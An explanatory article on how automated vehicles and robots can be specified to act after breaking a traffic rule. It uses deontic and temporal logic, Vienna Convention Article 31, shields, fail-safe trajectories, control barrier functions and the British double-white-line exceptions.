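# What autonomous vehicles and robots should do after a rule has been broken

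## What a rule for after a violation is

Most traffic rules cover ordinary driving. Drivers must keep to their own side of a solid line, leave a safe gap to the vehicle in front and give way to people on a crossing. A smaller group of rules applies only once something has gone wrong. A driver who has hit somebody must stop, and a driver who has broken down on a motorway must try to get the vehicle off the carriageway. Logicians call such a duty a contrary-to-duty obligation when it arises because someone has broken another rule. The philosopher Roderick Chisholm published an early puzzle about these obligations in 1963. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Contrary-to-Duty Paradox* lists everyday cases: someone who has hurt a friend should apologise, and a borrower who keeps library books too long must pay a fine.

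An automated vehicle or robot will also sometimes break a rule, because of a fault, a wrong prediction, or someone else leaving it no lawful option. Its designers must decide in advance how it should behave afterwards. Computer scientists faced this problem in other systems decades ago. McNamara and Prakken's *Introduction*, an overview of deontic logic (the logic of obligation and permission), cites 1987 work in which Khosla and Maibaum discussed using that logic to specify what a computer system must do to correct itself after it fails to perform as it should.

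### One drive, four situations

An automated car is travelling along a country road with one lane in each direction and a solid line between them. Ahead, a van has stalled at the edge of the car's 3.5-metre lane, leaving 1.5 metres between the van and the line. The car is too wide for that gap, so it crosses the line, passes the van and returns to its lane. A few kilometres later another driver overtakes it at 50 km/h and pulls in eight metres ahead, a gap of little more than half a second. In the next town the car approaches a pedestrian crossing too fast, brakes late and touches a woman who is already on it. She falls and injures her wrist.

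Whether the car broke a rule when it passed the van depends on the wording of the local code. Some codes contain an exception, a written condition under which the rule does not apply, and a car that meets the condition has not committed a violation. The United Nations' *Convention on Road Traffic* (1968), usually called the Vienna Convention, has such an exception for road works. The treaty has 91 parties, not including the United States. Under Article 34, drivers passing road-work equipment in operation may disregard the articles on overtaking and on passing oncoming traffic "to the extent necessary" if they take all due precautions. A stalled van is not road-work equipment, so the car in the example would need another exception in national law.

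If national law has no exception for passing a stopped van, crossing the line is a violation, though perhaps a justified one. For example, the van's driver might step out from behind his door when the car is too close to stop in time, and swerving into the empty oncoming lane might be the only way to miss him. Obeying the rule would then do more harm than breaking it. But the rule still applies, so the car remains in violation until it returns to its own lane, and it ought to do so. A car using an exception also has to return, but because the exception lapses once the car has passed the van. The two manoeuvres can look identical, even though one is lawful throughout and the other is a breach followed by a repair.

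The collision at the crossing is the car's own unjustified violation. Article 21 of the Convention requires drivers at a crossing without signals to approach slowly enough not to endanger anyone on it, and to stop if necessary. The car approached too fast, and slowing down would not have caused greater harm.

The driver who pulled in eight metres ahead presents the automated car with a different kind of violation, one committed by someone else. Article 14 requires drivers to make sure, before they move over, that they will not endanger others. But Article 13 requires the driver behind to keep a sufficient distance. Read literally, it puts the automated car in breach as soon as the other vehicle is in front of it, although the car's own driving has not changed. The stalled van also appears to be someone else's violation, because Article 23 prohibits standing beside a line that traffic may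 not cross when less than three metres of carriageway remain between the vehicle and the line.

### The parts of a norm

Each of these rules is a norm, a standard for acceptable behaviour, and norms come in three basic kinds. An obligation requires something, a prohibition forbids it, and a permission allows it. Legislators tend to mark the difference with fixed words. *Logical Modalities within the European AI Act* (Lawniczak, 2025) found that the Act uses "shall" for obligations, "shall not" for prohibitions, and "may" or "is empowered to" for permissions.

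Neufeld's dissertation on software that learns by reward and punishment, *Norm Compliance for Reinforcement Learning Agents* (2023), gives the definitions in a form that a machine can use. A norm has a trigger, the condition that brings it into force, and a target, the thing it requires. The formula O(A | B) means that A is obligatory when B is true. A prohibition of A is an obligation of not-A. A violation occurs when B is true and A is not. A permission cannot be violated, so a driver who is permitted to turn right does nothing wrong by going straight on.

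The difference between weak and strong permission matters for the van. An action is weakly permitted when no norm forbids it. It is strongly permitted when a norm expressly allows it, often as an exception to a general prohibition, as with the written exception for passing an obstacle. *Modeling Contrary-to-Duty with CP-nets* (Calegari, Loreggia and colleagues, 2020) treats an express permission to do something or not do it as a sign that the lawmaker is indifferent between the two, and treats silence as no sign of the lawmaker's attitude. A designer who reads silence in a traffic code as consent is therefore assuming something the code does not support.

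A primary norm is the rule that applies first, such as O(stay on own side | solid line). A secondary duty applies because a primary norm has been broken. An example is O(return to own side | solid line and not on own side), whose condition includes the violation of the first rule. A prohibition alone does not specify what a car should do once it is across the line.

The trigger also depends on what the machine perceives. Lawniczak points out that under Article 20 of the EU law, a provider must take corrective action once it considers, or has reason to consider, that its system does not conform. The duty therefore depends on what the provider believes, which can be wrong. Similarly, if a vehicle's sensors and software do not register the contact with the woman's arm, the software will not activate any duty that depends on a detected collision, whatever the law requires.

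The duty does not always fall on whoever broke the rule. Lawniczak gives the example of a "notified body", an organisation that assesses whether AI systems conform to the law. If the body no longer meets its own requirements, the public authority above it must restrict, suspend or withdraw its designation. Similarly, when a driver pulls in too close in front of an automated car, the automated car has to open up the gap again.

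Neufeld separates two relations that a secondary duty can have to the primary norm. In a compensatory relation, performing the secondary duty makes up for the breach, so the agent may in principle break the primary norm as often as it likes if it performs the secondary duty each time. Late delivery under a commercial contract with an agreed penalty is close to this. In a sub-ideal relation, the agent should never break the primary norm while it has a choice, and the secondary duty only makes the outcome less bad. The crossing is a sub-ideal case. A specification that merely lists "don't hit the pedestrian" and "hit the pedestrian, then stop and report" as alternatives would treat them as equally acceptable, which no sensible designer wants.

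### Article 31 of the Vienna Convention

Traffic law already sets out secondary duties for human drivers in some detail. Article 31 of the 1968 United Nations Convention on Road Traffic covers behaviour after an accident and applies to "every driver or other road-user involved". Those involved must stop as soon as they can without causing additional danger to traffic, try to ensure traffic safety at the site, and identify themselves if others involved ask. If someone has been injured or killed, they must also notify the police and stay at the scene, or return to it, until the police arrive, unless the police let them leave or they have to help the injured or need attention themselves. After a death or serious injury, they must also try to keep the site unchanged, including any traces that might help determine responsibility, as far as traffic safety allows.

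Article 31 leaves any duty to help the injured to national law, though it accepts helping them as a reason to leave the scene. Countries need not impose the part about the police where nobody is seriously hurt and nobody involved asks for the police, and Germany entered a reservation that exempts it from that part entirely. The duties after a collision therefore vary even among parties to the treaty.

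After the woman was injured at the crossing, a human driver's duties would have been fairly clear. He would have had to stop, make the scene safe, give his name on request, call the police and wait. An automated car can stop and switch on its hazard lights, but it has no name of its own to give and cannot put a coat under someone's head. The statutes on automated vehicles determine which person or company must act in its place.

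The trigger in Article 31 is an accident, not a violation, so the duties bind careful and careless drivers alike, and the pedestrian too. They are secondary duties when the accident came from a breach, as it did here, and ordinary conditional duties when nobody broke a rule. Lawniczak draws a similar line in the EU law, where a duty that follows an unwelcome change of circumstances is "just a normal obligation" if the change did not breach an earlier obligation. The wider trigger is also easier for engineers to implement. A vehicle has some chance of detecting that it has touched a person, but to work out within a second who was at fault, it would have to apply the whole traffic code to incomplete evidence.

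Other articles also attach duties to a forced stop, and some add a second duty for when the driver cannot fulfil the first. The Convention prohibits standing on a motorway outside marked parking sites. A driver whose vehicle is forced to stop there must try to move it off the carriageway and, if he cannot, must at once signal its presence to approaching traffic. A driver forced to stop on a level crossing must likewise try to move the vehicle off the track and, if he cannot, do everything possible to warn the train drivers. For a van like the one in the example, forced to halt on a country road where standing is prohibited, the Convention only recommends that national law require a warning device at a sufficient distance. All these provisions apply whether or not the driver was to blame for the breakdown.

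### Why two kinds of world are not enough

Standard deontic logic cannot express such a duty. As McNamara and Prakken explain, it counts something as obligatory when it is true in every ideal world, meaning every world where things go as the norms require. The car doesn't hit the woman in any ideal world, so it never stops and reports a collision there, and the logic yields no obligation to do so. Sorting worlds into ideal and non-ideal doesn't help, because after the collision the car is in a non-ideal world whether it stops and reports or drives off. Calegari and colleagues conclude that the logic needs several levels of better and worse. No collision is best, a collision followed by the required stop is worse, and a collision followed by flight is worse still.

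### "Always" and "eventually"

Rules for driving also have to mention time, so engineers often write them in temporal logic, a formal language for statements about sequences of states. Many of these rules use two operators. "Always", written G, means that something holds now and at every later moment, as in *always, the car is not across the solid line*. "Eventually", written F, means that something holds now or at some later moment, as in *eventually, the car is stationary*, which a rule could require from the moment of a collision. The two can be nested, so G(collision → F stationary) means that whenever there is a collision, the car is stationary then or at some later time.

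The operators correspond to the distinction in Neufeld's dissertation between maintenance and achievement obligations. A maintenance obligation requires its target to hold for as long as the trigger is true, like wearing a helmet while cycling. An achievement obligation requires its target to hold only at some point after the trigger. Primary norms of the road are often maintenance obligations, while duties to stop or to report are achievement obligations. Plain "eventually" is too weak for these duties because it has no deadline. A car that hit someone, drove on for twenty minutes and then parked at its depot would satisfy the formula. The deadline in Article 31 is "as soon as he can", which a designer must turn into a time or a distance.

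### Automated driving systems and where they stop

An automated driving system, or ADS, is the hardware and software that performs the whole driving task while engaged. The term is now in the Vienna Convention. *Amendments to Article 1 and new Article 34bis* (2021), printed in the Dutch treaty series Tractatenblad, gives the proposed definition of an ADS as a system that uses hardware and software to exercise dynamic control of a vehicle on a sustained basis. The United Nations recorded the amendment's acceptance in January 2022.

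When an ADS cannot continue its trip, because a sensor has failed or the road ahead is outside what it can handle, it is meant to bring the vehicle to a minimal risk condition, a stable stopped state. This requirement resembles a secondary duty, but it can apply when no one has broken a rule. It also covers less, since a car that has stopped after the collision has met only the first demand of Article 31 and must still deal with the safety of the site, the police and the woman's request for a name. Stopping can even create a new breach. For example, if the automated car had given up behind the van and halted in the middle of its lane, it too would have been standing less than three metres from the solid line.

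Engineers, logicians and lawmakers have taken five approaches to specifying rules and what should happen after a violation. Rules can be hard limits that every acceptable plan must satisfy, so the planning software discards any path that breaks one. They can include written exceptions, so that a car passing a stalled van under the stated conditions breaks no rule. They can be ranked by importance, so that when no path satisfies them all, the vehicle takes the one that breaks them least. Designers can also write explicit secondary duties, which state what the vehicle must do after a given breach. Or the law can assign the duties that follow a breach to people and companies, such as the operator or the manufacturer, who must make sure someone carries them out.

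## Hard limits, and why they give no guidance once broken

The simplest way to give a vehicle a traffic rule is as a hard limit, which engineers call a hard constraint. *Integrating Legal and Logical Specifications in Perception, Prediction, and Planning* (Manas, Keser and Knoll, 2025) surveys how they do this. If a rule can be written as an inequality, such as "the gap to the vehicle ahead is at least 20 metres", they can put it directly into the software that computes the car's path. The same works for speed limits and solid lines. Some systems apply the rule earlier, when the car selects a manoeuvre. In a planner by Han and colleagues, for example, a no-passing zone disables lane changes for overtaking, so the software never computes an overtaking path.

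Hard constraints prevent bad trade-offs. If a planner weighs running red lights against travel time, a long enough delay will make running one worthwhile. A hard constraint rules this out no matter how much time the car would save.

Hard constraints are also well suited to formal proof. According to a survey by Manas and colleagues, Rizaldi and colleagues wrote several traffic rules in Isabelle/HOL, a program that checks mathematical proofs, and built rule checkers whose logic they had proved correct. Such a checker cannot miss a violation because of a programming error, though it can still give wrong results if the sensor data is bad. Manas and colleagues suggest that certified monitoring might become part of a vehicle's safety case, the manufacturer's structured argument that the vehicle is safe.

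Monitoring is easy for a related reason. *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding* (Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues, 2017) defines a safety specification as a rule whose violations always show up after a finite time. From that point on, nothing that happens later can satisfy the rule. "Never cross the solid line" is such a rule, so a monitor can report a violation with certainty as soon as a wheel is over the line. "Eventually stop" is not, because a car that is still moving might stop later. Once a safety rule is broken, it can't help the car choose what to do next, because it stays broken whatever the car does.

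### Shields

A shield is a program that checks the actions of another program and blocks the forbidden ones. Alshiekh and colleagues designed theirs for reinforcement learning, in which software learns by trial, reward and punishment. They compute the shield in advance from the safety specification and a simplified model of the surroundings. The shield can either give the learning agent a list of safe actions to choose from, or check the action the agent has chosen and replace it only if it would break a rule. Their examples of driving rules are to stay in the correct lane, never jump a red light and never exceed the speed limit.

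Computing the shield involves modeling the task as a game between the car and its environment. In each round the environment makes a move, such as a pedestrian stepping out, and the car responds. The car wins if it never enters an unsafe state. The winning region is the set of states from which the car can stay safe whatever the environment does, and the shield allows only actions that keep the car in that region. In the paper's example, a car is heading for a cliff. The shield has to slow it down long before the edge, because beyond a certain point no braking will be enough.

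The guarantee holds while the agent is still learning, even if it drives badly at first. But Zheng, Zhang and colleagues (2026) warn in *Contingency Planning for Safety-Critical Autonomous Vehicles* that a shield is only as reliable as its model, so an icy road that nobody modelled can make both the shield and the planner fail.

Shields are also still mostly a research technique. According to *Easy-to-Use Shielding for Reinforcement Learning* (2026), researchers have studied the theory well but have rarely applied it in reinforcement learning. *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Probabilistic Option Shielding* (2026) extends shields from single actions to longer manoeuvres. In LogiCity, a simulator of simplified city traffic, the extended shields led to considerably fewer safety violations than no shield or single-action shields. Tests in more realistic driving simulators are still to come.

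### A stop in reserve

Motion planners use a similar idea, the fail-safe trajectory. This is a backup path, usually ending in a stop, that the planner has already checked against the worst that nearby road users might do. *Tackling Occlusions & Limited Sensor Range with Set-based Safety Verification* (2018) explains by induction why this works. The car starts in a safe state with a verified fail-safe trajectory. At each planning step, the software looks for a preferred path that will leave the car with another verified fail-safe trajectory at the next step. If it cannot find one, the car follows the fail-safe trajectory from the previous step. The car is therefore always on a verified path.

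For example, a car travelling at 50 km/h that can brake at 6 m/s² needs about 16 metres to stop. If it kept a fail-safe trajectory in reserve, it would slow down before coming within that distance of a pedestrian crossing, unless it had established that nobody could step out in time. The car that injured the woman at the crossing approached too fast, and this check would have slowed it down.

Several systems include traffic rules in the check. *Better Safe Than Sorry* (2024) describes a verifier that tests whether the planned path obeys the traffic rules and the vehicle's physical limits, and whether the fail-safe trajectory avoids everywhere others might be. *SafetyNet* (2021) applies a similar test to paths from a machine-learned planner. Its software labels any path that breaks a traffic rule "infeasible" and drives the most similar feasible path instead. *Online Verification Concept for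 Autonomous Vehicles* (2020) lists six requirements for a safe trajectory, including obeying the applicable rules of conduct and staying within the limits of tyre friction.

Recursive feasibility is the property that an acceptable continuation always exists. Zheng and colleagues point out that proofs of it assume other road users behave as modelled, for instance by obeying traffic rules. If those road users behave differently, the fail-safe manoeuvre might itself cause a collision.

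### TrafficSignBench

The best recent evidence that vehicles need explicit rules comes from *TrafficSignBench*, a simulation benchmark published in September 2026. Smirnova, Zinkovich and colleagues programmed the rules for 34 traffic signs into a driving simulator, with an automatic violation checker for each rule. They used Russian signs as their reference and found that the six other countries they examined have equivalents for 84% to 100% of them.

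The signs produce 29 types of scenario, covering giving way, speed, obstacles and the choice of route. The researchers placed the signs on fragments of real Moscow streets and arranged the scenes so that a car was unlikely to comply by accident. In many route scenes, the forbidden street is the shorter way to the destination. In scenes about giving way, a line of cars on the main road sets off just as the test car arrives. The test set contains 5,800 scenes.

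Eight standard planners, which had no access to the rules, scored between 2.9% and 9.0%. A run counts towards this score only if the car both obeys the sign and reaches its destination. CaRL, which scored lowest, reached its destination in 73.7% of runs but broke the rule in nearly all of those runs, so getting stuck doesn't explain the low scores. The researchers then added explicit constraints, such as hard braking before a stop line, without changing the planners themselves. CaRL's score rose to 80.0%. The eight constrained planners scored between 64.3% and 80.0% and obeyed the sign in at least 94.3% of runs.

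The comparison favours explicit rules by design, because the standard planners could not see the signs while the constrained ones received perfect information about them. It shows that planners don't pick up these rules just by learning to drive, but it is weaker evidence for hard constraints in particular. The researchers retrained one of the standard planners, PlanT-2, on successful runs by the constrained planners. With no hard constraint on its driving, it then obeyed the sign in 96.6% of runs, and its score rose from 5.9% to 72.3%. When they hid the identity of the signs from it in a smaller test, its score fell from 72.8% to 15.4%. So a vehicle needs the rule in explicit form somewhere, but having it in the training data may be enough.

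For each run, the benchmark's checker records only whether the car broke the rule, not what it did afterwards. A car that turns into a one-way street and immediately reverses out gets the same mark as one that drives the whole street against traffic. Each scene also tests mainly one rule, so the benchmark does not systematically test what planners do when two rules conflict.

### After the first crossing

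Shields and fail-safe trajectories do not always work, so vehicles also need rules for what to do after a breach. Zheng and colleagues describe an "inevitable failure set", the states from which no available control can prevent a failure. If the car detects a hazard only after entering that set, the planner cannot prevent the breach. The car may also break a rule because it has no better option, as when it passes the stalled van.

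Suppose the car is 1.8 metres wide and keeps half a metre clear of the van. Since the van leaves only 1.5 metres, the car ends up 0.8 metres over the solid line. Its only rule about the line is *always, the car is not across the line*. Once the car has crossed, nothing it does next can make that rule true for the drive. This follows directly from Alshiekh and colleagues' definition of a safety specification. The rule is false whether the car returns to its lane after the van or drives on in the oncoming lane for a kilometre, so a planner that checks only whether a path satisfies the rule has no basis for choosing to return.

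An obvious improvement is to measure how badly the car breaks the rule. Signal temporal logic, a temporal logic for continuous quantities, does this with robustness, a number that is positive when a path satisfies the rule and negative when it does not. Manas and colleagues recommend it for vague rules such as keeping a "sufficient" distance, where a margin is more useful than a yes or no. For an "always" rule, the usual robustness is the value at the worst moment. If d(t) is the distance from the car's outer edge to the line at time t, positive inside the lane and negative beyond it, then:

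robustness = the minimum of d(t) over all times t

Robustness penalises a deeper breach, but it doesn't depend on how long the breach lasts. Suppose two cars are both 0.8 metres over the line. One returns to its lane at once, while the other drifts back to 0.5 metres over and stays there. Both score −0.8, because 0.8 metres is the furthest either car went. Restarting the calculation when both cars are 0.8 metres over doesn't help, because that is still the furthest point. The score would change only if a car went further out, for example to 0.9 metres.

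A designer might instead add a second rule that applies once the car is across the line. Neufeld, Bartocci and Ciabattoni (2022), in *On Normative Reinforcement Learning via Safe Reinforcement Learning*, proved that this adds nothing if the specification requires compliance with every rule. Written in temporal logic, the two rules together are:

G(not across) and G(across → F not across)

If a drive satisfies the first part, the car is never across the line, so the second part never applies and is trivially true. If a drive breaks the first part, it fails the whole specification, whether or not the car returns. The combination is therefore equivalent to G(not across) alone.

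Neufeld and colleagues illustrated the result with a game in which a merchant collects wood and ore in a forest and carries them to a market. Bandits attack in certain dangerous areas, and the merchant can fight them, try to escape, or negotiate by unloading its goods. In the "pacifist" version, the merchant must never enter a dangerous area, but if it is in one, it must negotiate. Their algorithm turned these two norms into a temporal-logic specification with four clauses, which together meant only "never be in danger". Obeying the specification would have kept the merchant at home, because it could not leave its home area without crossing a dangerous one.

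They also tried a weaker standard, under which a path is acceptable if the merchant makes up for each broken norm by fulfilling its secondary duty. The original norm then no longer affected the choice of route. The best route led through both dangerous areas, and the merchant unloaded its goods in each, although it could have avoided one of them. The weaker standard therefore treats every secondary duty as mere compensation, even in a case like the collision at the crossing.

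The two results about specifications are proved under a few stated conditions and do not depend on the game. The merchant's routes only illustrate them. The team picked the best compliant routes by hand instead of running these specifications as shields, because the shielding software was still under development.

The last problem concerns the optimiser, the part of the planner that searches for the best path among those that satisfy every constraint. Zheng and colleagues require each path to start at the car's current state and every state on it, including the first, to lie in the safe set. If the car is already outside the safe set, no path qualifies, so the optimiser returns no plan. Exempting the current state doesn't help much. If the planner works in steps of a tenth of a second, a car that is 0.8 metres over the line cannot get back within one step, so the next state breaks the constraint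 too.

Another driver can cause the same failure. When someone pulls in eight metres ahead, the car's safe set shrinks at once, and a state that was safe a moment ago is now outside it. Zheng and colleagues report that during aggressive cut-ins a poorly constructed safety filter can be left with no admissible control. Shields can fail in the same way. *Towards Responsible AI* (2025) describes a car that has a separate shield for each nearby pedestrian and may take only actions that every shield allows. Such an action may not exist, in which case the shield's behaviour is undefined.

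### Slack variables

Engineers have several techniques for dealing with these problems, some of which are secondary duties under another name. A technique counts as a secondary duty only if it takes effect because of the breach and specifies what the car should do about it, while the original rule stays in force.

The most common technique is the slack variable, which lets the planner exceed a limit in return for a penalty. The constraint d(t) ≥ 0 becomes d(t) ≥ −s(t), where the slack s(t) is zero or more, and the planner adds w times the total slack to the objective it minimises. This rule alone can then no longer make every plan infeasible.

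If the planner uses one allowance for the whole path, both cars from the robustness example need 0.8 metres and tie again. If it uses a separate allowance for each moment and adds them up, the tie breaks, because a car that moves steadily back over one second accumulates 0.4 metre-seconds of violation, while a car that stays half a metre over for 20 seconds accumulates 10. Unless w is very small, the planner will return to the lane.

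With slack, however, the rule is no longer a hard constraint. The planner will break it whenever doing so improves the rest of its objective by more than the penalty. The penalty is also the same before and after a breach. Slack therefore weakens the primary norm instead of adding a secondary duty, even if the resulting driving looks similar. Designers can set the penalty very high or relax the least important rules first, as ranked systems do. *Norm Compliance in Reinforcement Learning Agents via Restraining Bolts* (Neufeld, Ciabattoni and Tulcan, 2024) uses a related method for learning agents, which receive separate penalties for violating different norms.

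### Monitors that reset

A monitor can also record the violation and start again. If it restarts once the car is back in its lane, the rule is usable for the rest of the drive but gives no guidance while the car is still over the line. If the monitor restarts every tenth of a second instead, it counts about 10 violations for a car that returns in a second and 200 for a car that stays over for 20 seconds. A planner instructed to minimise this count will return to the lane, but restarting the monitor does not itself require the car to return.

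Some shields have a recovery period with a similar reset. *Shield Synthesis* (2015), by Bloem and colleagues, describes shields that override a faulty controller and hand back control within a fixed number of steps, k. The basic design assumes that no second violation occurs during the recovery, and a variant sets the count back to k if one does. In *Synthesis of Admissible Shields* (2019), Humphrey, Könighofer and colleagues found that no such shield existed for a mission-planning problem with drones. They designed a more flexible kind that works with the controller to recover as soon as possible and can handle further failures during recovery.

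"Recovery" here means that the controller is in charge again. The shield corrects the controller's wrong output instantly, before the vehicle can act on it, so these shields don't specify what to do after the vehicle has broken a rule.

### Fallback stops

Fallback stops look more like secondary duties. In Zheng and colleagues' "fail-safe supervision", a supervisor takes over when the car cannot continue its trip and brings it to a minimal risk condition, such as a stop on the shoulder. The goal changes from staying in a safe set of states forever to reaching a particular set within a finite time. This gives the car a definite task but, like plain "eventually", sets no deadline, because any finite time is allowed.

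A fault usually triggers the stop, rather than a breach. The formal definition also requires the car to stay in the safe set until it stops, so it does not cover a stop that begins after a breach, when the car is already outside that set. An engineer can still program the car to brake from any state. Braking would be the right first move after the collision at the crossing, but a car that stopped 0.8 metres over the line beside a stalled van would be in the way of oncoming traffic. Zheng and colleagues add that current designs rarely connect these formal stops to regulatory definitions of a minimal risk condition.

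### Control barrier functions

A control barrier function comes closest to a true secondary duty. It is a quantity h that is positive inside the safe set, zero at its edge and negative outside. For the solid line, h can simply be the distance d from before. A filter takes the planner's command and changes it as little as possible so that

h′ ≥ −αh

where h′ is the rate at which h changes and α is a positive constant that the designer chooses. Inside the lane, h is positive, so the car may approach the line, but more and more slowly as it gets closer. Outside, h is negative, which makes −αh positive, so h has to increase and the car has to move back.

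The condition also sets how quickly the breach must shrink, because it implies that h(t) ≥ h(0)e^(−αt). With α = 1 per second, a breach of 1 metre shrinks to at most 0.37 metres after one second. For the car that is 0.8 metres over the line, the limit is 0.29 metres after one second and 0.11 metres after two. The limit never reaches zero, so a designer who wants the car fully back by a certain time has to place the boundary slightly inside the lane. Zheng and colleagues give a version for planners that work in discrete steps, in which h at the next step must be at least (1 − γ) times its present value. With γ = 0.1, a breach shrinks by at least a tenth at each step. They use the condition to keep a car in the safe set once it is there, but the same inequality also moves a car outside the set back towards it, provided the car can move sideways fast enough.

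Unlike an "always" formula, this condition depends only on the present state, so an earlier breach does not make it false. The primary norm also still applies, because a car inside its lane may not leave it. The condition is therefore a real secondary duty to return at a certain rate, which applies because the car is over the line. Engineers have used a similar filter to respond to cut-ins on motorways.

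While the car is beside the van, the condition still requires it to move back towards its lane immediately, even though the van is in the way. A second barrier function that keeps the car clear of the van forbids this, so the filter has no solution. Zheng and colleagues describe a partial remedy by Chen and colleagues, in which the filter keeps the car in states from which a prepared backup manoeuvre still works. This guarantees a solution under the stated assumptions, but it confines the car to a smaller region than it could safely use.

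Collisions are harder still, because a distance rule can require the car to drive away from the person it hit. Suppose the rule is to keep at least 1 metre from pedestrians, and after the collision the pedestrian is lying 0.4 metres from the stationary car. Then h, the distance minus the required 1 metre, is −0.6 metres, and with α = 1 per second the condition requires the distance to grow by at least 0.6 metres per second. The car breaks the condition if it stays where it is. A slack variable on the same distance would also reward driving away. Article 31 of the Vienna Convention instead requires the driver to stop and to notify the police, and no distance to a boundary can represent the duty to notify. A sensible designer would switch off the distance rule after a collision and make the car stop, but would have to write that as a new rule with its own trigger.

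## Exceptions in traffic law: crossing a solid line to pass an obstacle

British law lets a driver cross a solid line to pass a stationary vehicle, so the car in the example commits no violation if it passes the stalled van properly, and it has nothing to repair afterward. If the car treated the line as a hard limit, it could only wait behind the van. On this view, much apparent rule-breaking is lawful, and designers need to encode the whole rule, including its exceptions.

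### The British rule on double white lines

*The Traffic Signs Regulations and General Directions 2016* sets out what British road markings require. Where a road has double white lines and the line nearer the driver is solid, every vehicle must keep that line on its right. The regulations then list eight purposes for which a vehicle may cross or straddle the line, if doing so is both safe and necessary:

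- to enter a side road or premises beside the road
- to pass a stationary vehicle
- because of circumstances outside the driver's control
- to avoid an accident
- to pass a road maintenance vehicle that is moving at 10 mph (16 km/h) or less and showing the prescribed sign
- to pass a bicycle moving at 10 mph or less
- to pass a horse moving at 10 mph or less
- to obey a police constable, traffic officer or traffic warden.

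If the example took place on such a road in Britain, it would be lawful to pass the van, and also to swerve across the line to avoid an accident when the van's driver stepped out.

The van has probably stopped legally too. The same marking prohibits stopping, except when a vehicle cannot proceed because of circumstances outside its driver's control. Another exception covers drivers who are legally required to stop. Without it, a driver who had a collision beside double white lines could be both required to stop and prohibited from stopping.

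These exceptions lift only the prohibitions imposed by the marking. For example, a driver who crosses the line to pass a van must still drive with due care.

### Guides and legislation

The Highway Code's *General rules, techniques and advice for all drivers and riders* summarises the rule on solid lines for the public. Its rule 129 lists exceptions for side roads, premises, stationary vehicles, and slow bicycles, horses and maintenance vehicles. It leaves out the exceptions for accidents, circumstances outside the driver's control and police directions. A checker built from rule 129 alone would report a violation whenever the car swerved over the line to avoid a crash.

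The Hong Kong Transport Department's *double white lines* states that drivers must not cross or drive on the lines if the nearer one is solid, and it lists no exceptions. But the British case shows that a guide can omit exceptions that the legislation contains, so a designer would have to check the legislation before making the car wait behind the van. If the legislation has no exception either, a driver who passes the van needs a general defence such as necessity.

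Queensland's rule 140, quoted in *Validation of Autonomous Vehicle Overtaking under Queensland Road Rules* (Bhuiyan, Governatori and colleagues, 2022), forbids overtaking unless the driver has a clear view of approaching traffic and can overtake safely. It doesn't require a particular reason for overtaking. The British rule on solid lines requires a permitted reason for crossing as well as safety, so a machine must establish more before it can use the exception.

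Bhuiyan and colleagues encode rule 140 as a general prohibition on overtaking, a permission to overtake when both conditions hold, and a priority rule that makes the permission override the prohibition. The Queensland Government's *Transport Operations (Road Use Management—Road Rules) Regulation 2009* is meant to provide rules largely the same as those elsewhere in Australia, so much of an encoding like this should also work in other states.

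### Turning the exception into a formula

The British exception for stationary vehicles can be built up in temporal logic from the base prohibition:

G(not across)

Let "blocked" mean that a stationary vehicle is in the car's lane, ahead of the car or beside it. Adding the exception gives a rule under which the car may be across the line only while its lane is blocked:

G(across → blocked)

The regulations also require the crossing to be safe and necessary:

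G(across → (blocked and safe and necessary))

Here, "safe" includes a clear view of oncoming traffic, which Queensland's rule lists separately. A designer can add the other seven purposes as alternatives to "blocked".

This formula treats the exception as a simple "unless", so every lawful pass ends in a reported violation. Once the car's rear bumper passes the van, the lane is no longer blocked, but the car is still 0.8 metres over the line. If it moves sideways at 0.4 metres per second, it needs two seconds to get back, and at 30 km/h it covers about 17 metres in that time. The formula is false throughout those two seconds.

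The same thing happens earlier if the van restarts and moves off while the car is beside it. The car crossed lawfully and has done nothing wrong since, but the rule is now broken for the rest of the drive.

A designer might therefore check the conditions only when the car starts to cross. But then the car could pass the van and carry on in the oncoming lane for a kilometre without breaking the rule. The exception needs one clause for crossing and another for returning:

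G(starts to cross → (blocked and safe and necessary))

G((across and not blocked) → F≤4s not across)

The second clause gives the car four seconds to return once its lane is free. It is written in metric temporal logic, a temporal logic whose operators can carry time limits. The British regulations set no time limit and don't expressly tell the driver to return. But once the van is behind the car, the car no longer needs to be across the line, so the duty to keep the line on the right applies again.

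These two clauses don't cover the case where an oncoming car appears when the automated car is halfway past the van. Crossing was safe when it started, so the first clause is satisfied, and the lane is still blocked, so the second doesn't apply. The formula would let the car stay where it is, in the path of the oncoming vehicle. For passes that become unsafe midway, the designer has to add a clause that allows the car either to finish or to brake and drop back behind the van. Such clauses resemble secondary duties, but the car has not broken any rule when they take effect.

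If the van moves off while the car is beside it, returning to its lane at once could cause a collision. The British exception for avoiding an accident probably covers the car while it cannot safely return. The exception doesn't specify whether the car should accelerate past the van or fall back. But if braking is safe, overtaking a moving van across a solid line is hard to justify as necessary.

Rule 140 has a similar problem. Bhuiyan and colleagues' system records an 11.1-second manoeuvre as 222 moments and can check any or all of them. If the driver loses the clear view halfway through, the permission to overtake lapses and the prohibition applies while the car is already alongside another.

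### Manas and Paschke's layered exceptions

Manas and Paschke (2023), in *Legal Compliance Checking of Autonomous Driving with Formalized Traffic Rule Exceptions*, developed a general method for adding exceptions to rules in metric temporal logic. A later survey by Manas and colleagues illustrates the method with a car crossing a solid line to pass a stalled vehicle, but the worked example in the original paper is a red light. The base rule, which they take from German law, is:

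G((at junction and light red) → (stop line in front and stopped))

They then add an exception for a car that must let an ambulance or other priority vehicle through:

G((at junction and light red) → ((stop line in front and stopped) or (priority vehicle behind and past stop line)))

The software stores each formula as a tree, with conditions such as "light red" at the ends of the branches and operations such as "and" where branches meet. A designer can add an exception as a new branch without retraining a neural network. Designers can also reuse conditions, which would suit the British regulations because they repeat five of the solid-line exceptions almost word for word for cycle lanes.

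Each condition needs a definition that the software can calculate from sensor data. In the paper, a car counts as stopped if its speed is at most 0.1 metres per second, and a stop line counts as in front of the car if it is within a metre and in the same lane.

Manas and Paschke tested the case of the red light with a priority vehicle behind and the case of a green light with a pedestrian on the crossing, where the car has to stop despite the signal. For each case, they used one scenario in which the car handled the exception correctly and one that they had altered so that it did not. They had to construct the failures by hand because recorded driving data rarely contains any. The four scenarios demonstrate the method but are too few to measure its reliability.

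In the altered ambulance scenario, the car stays behind the stop line and the ambulance hits it. Manas and Paschke count this as a failure to meet the specification, but the waiting car satisfies the formula as printed because it has stopped with the line in front of it. The exception permits the car to cross but doesn't require it to. To make waiting a violation here, a designer would need to add a separate obligation to make way.

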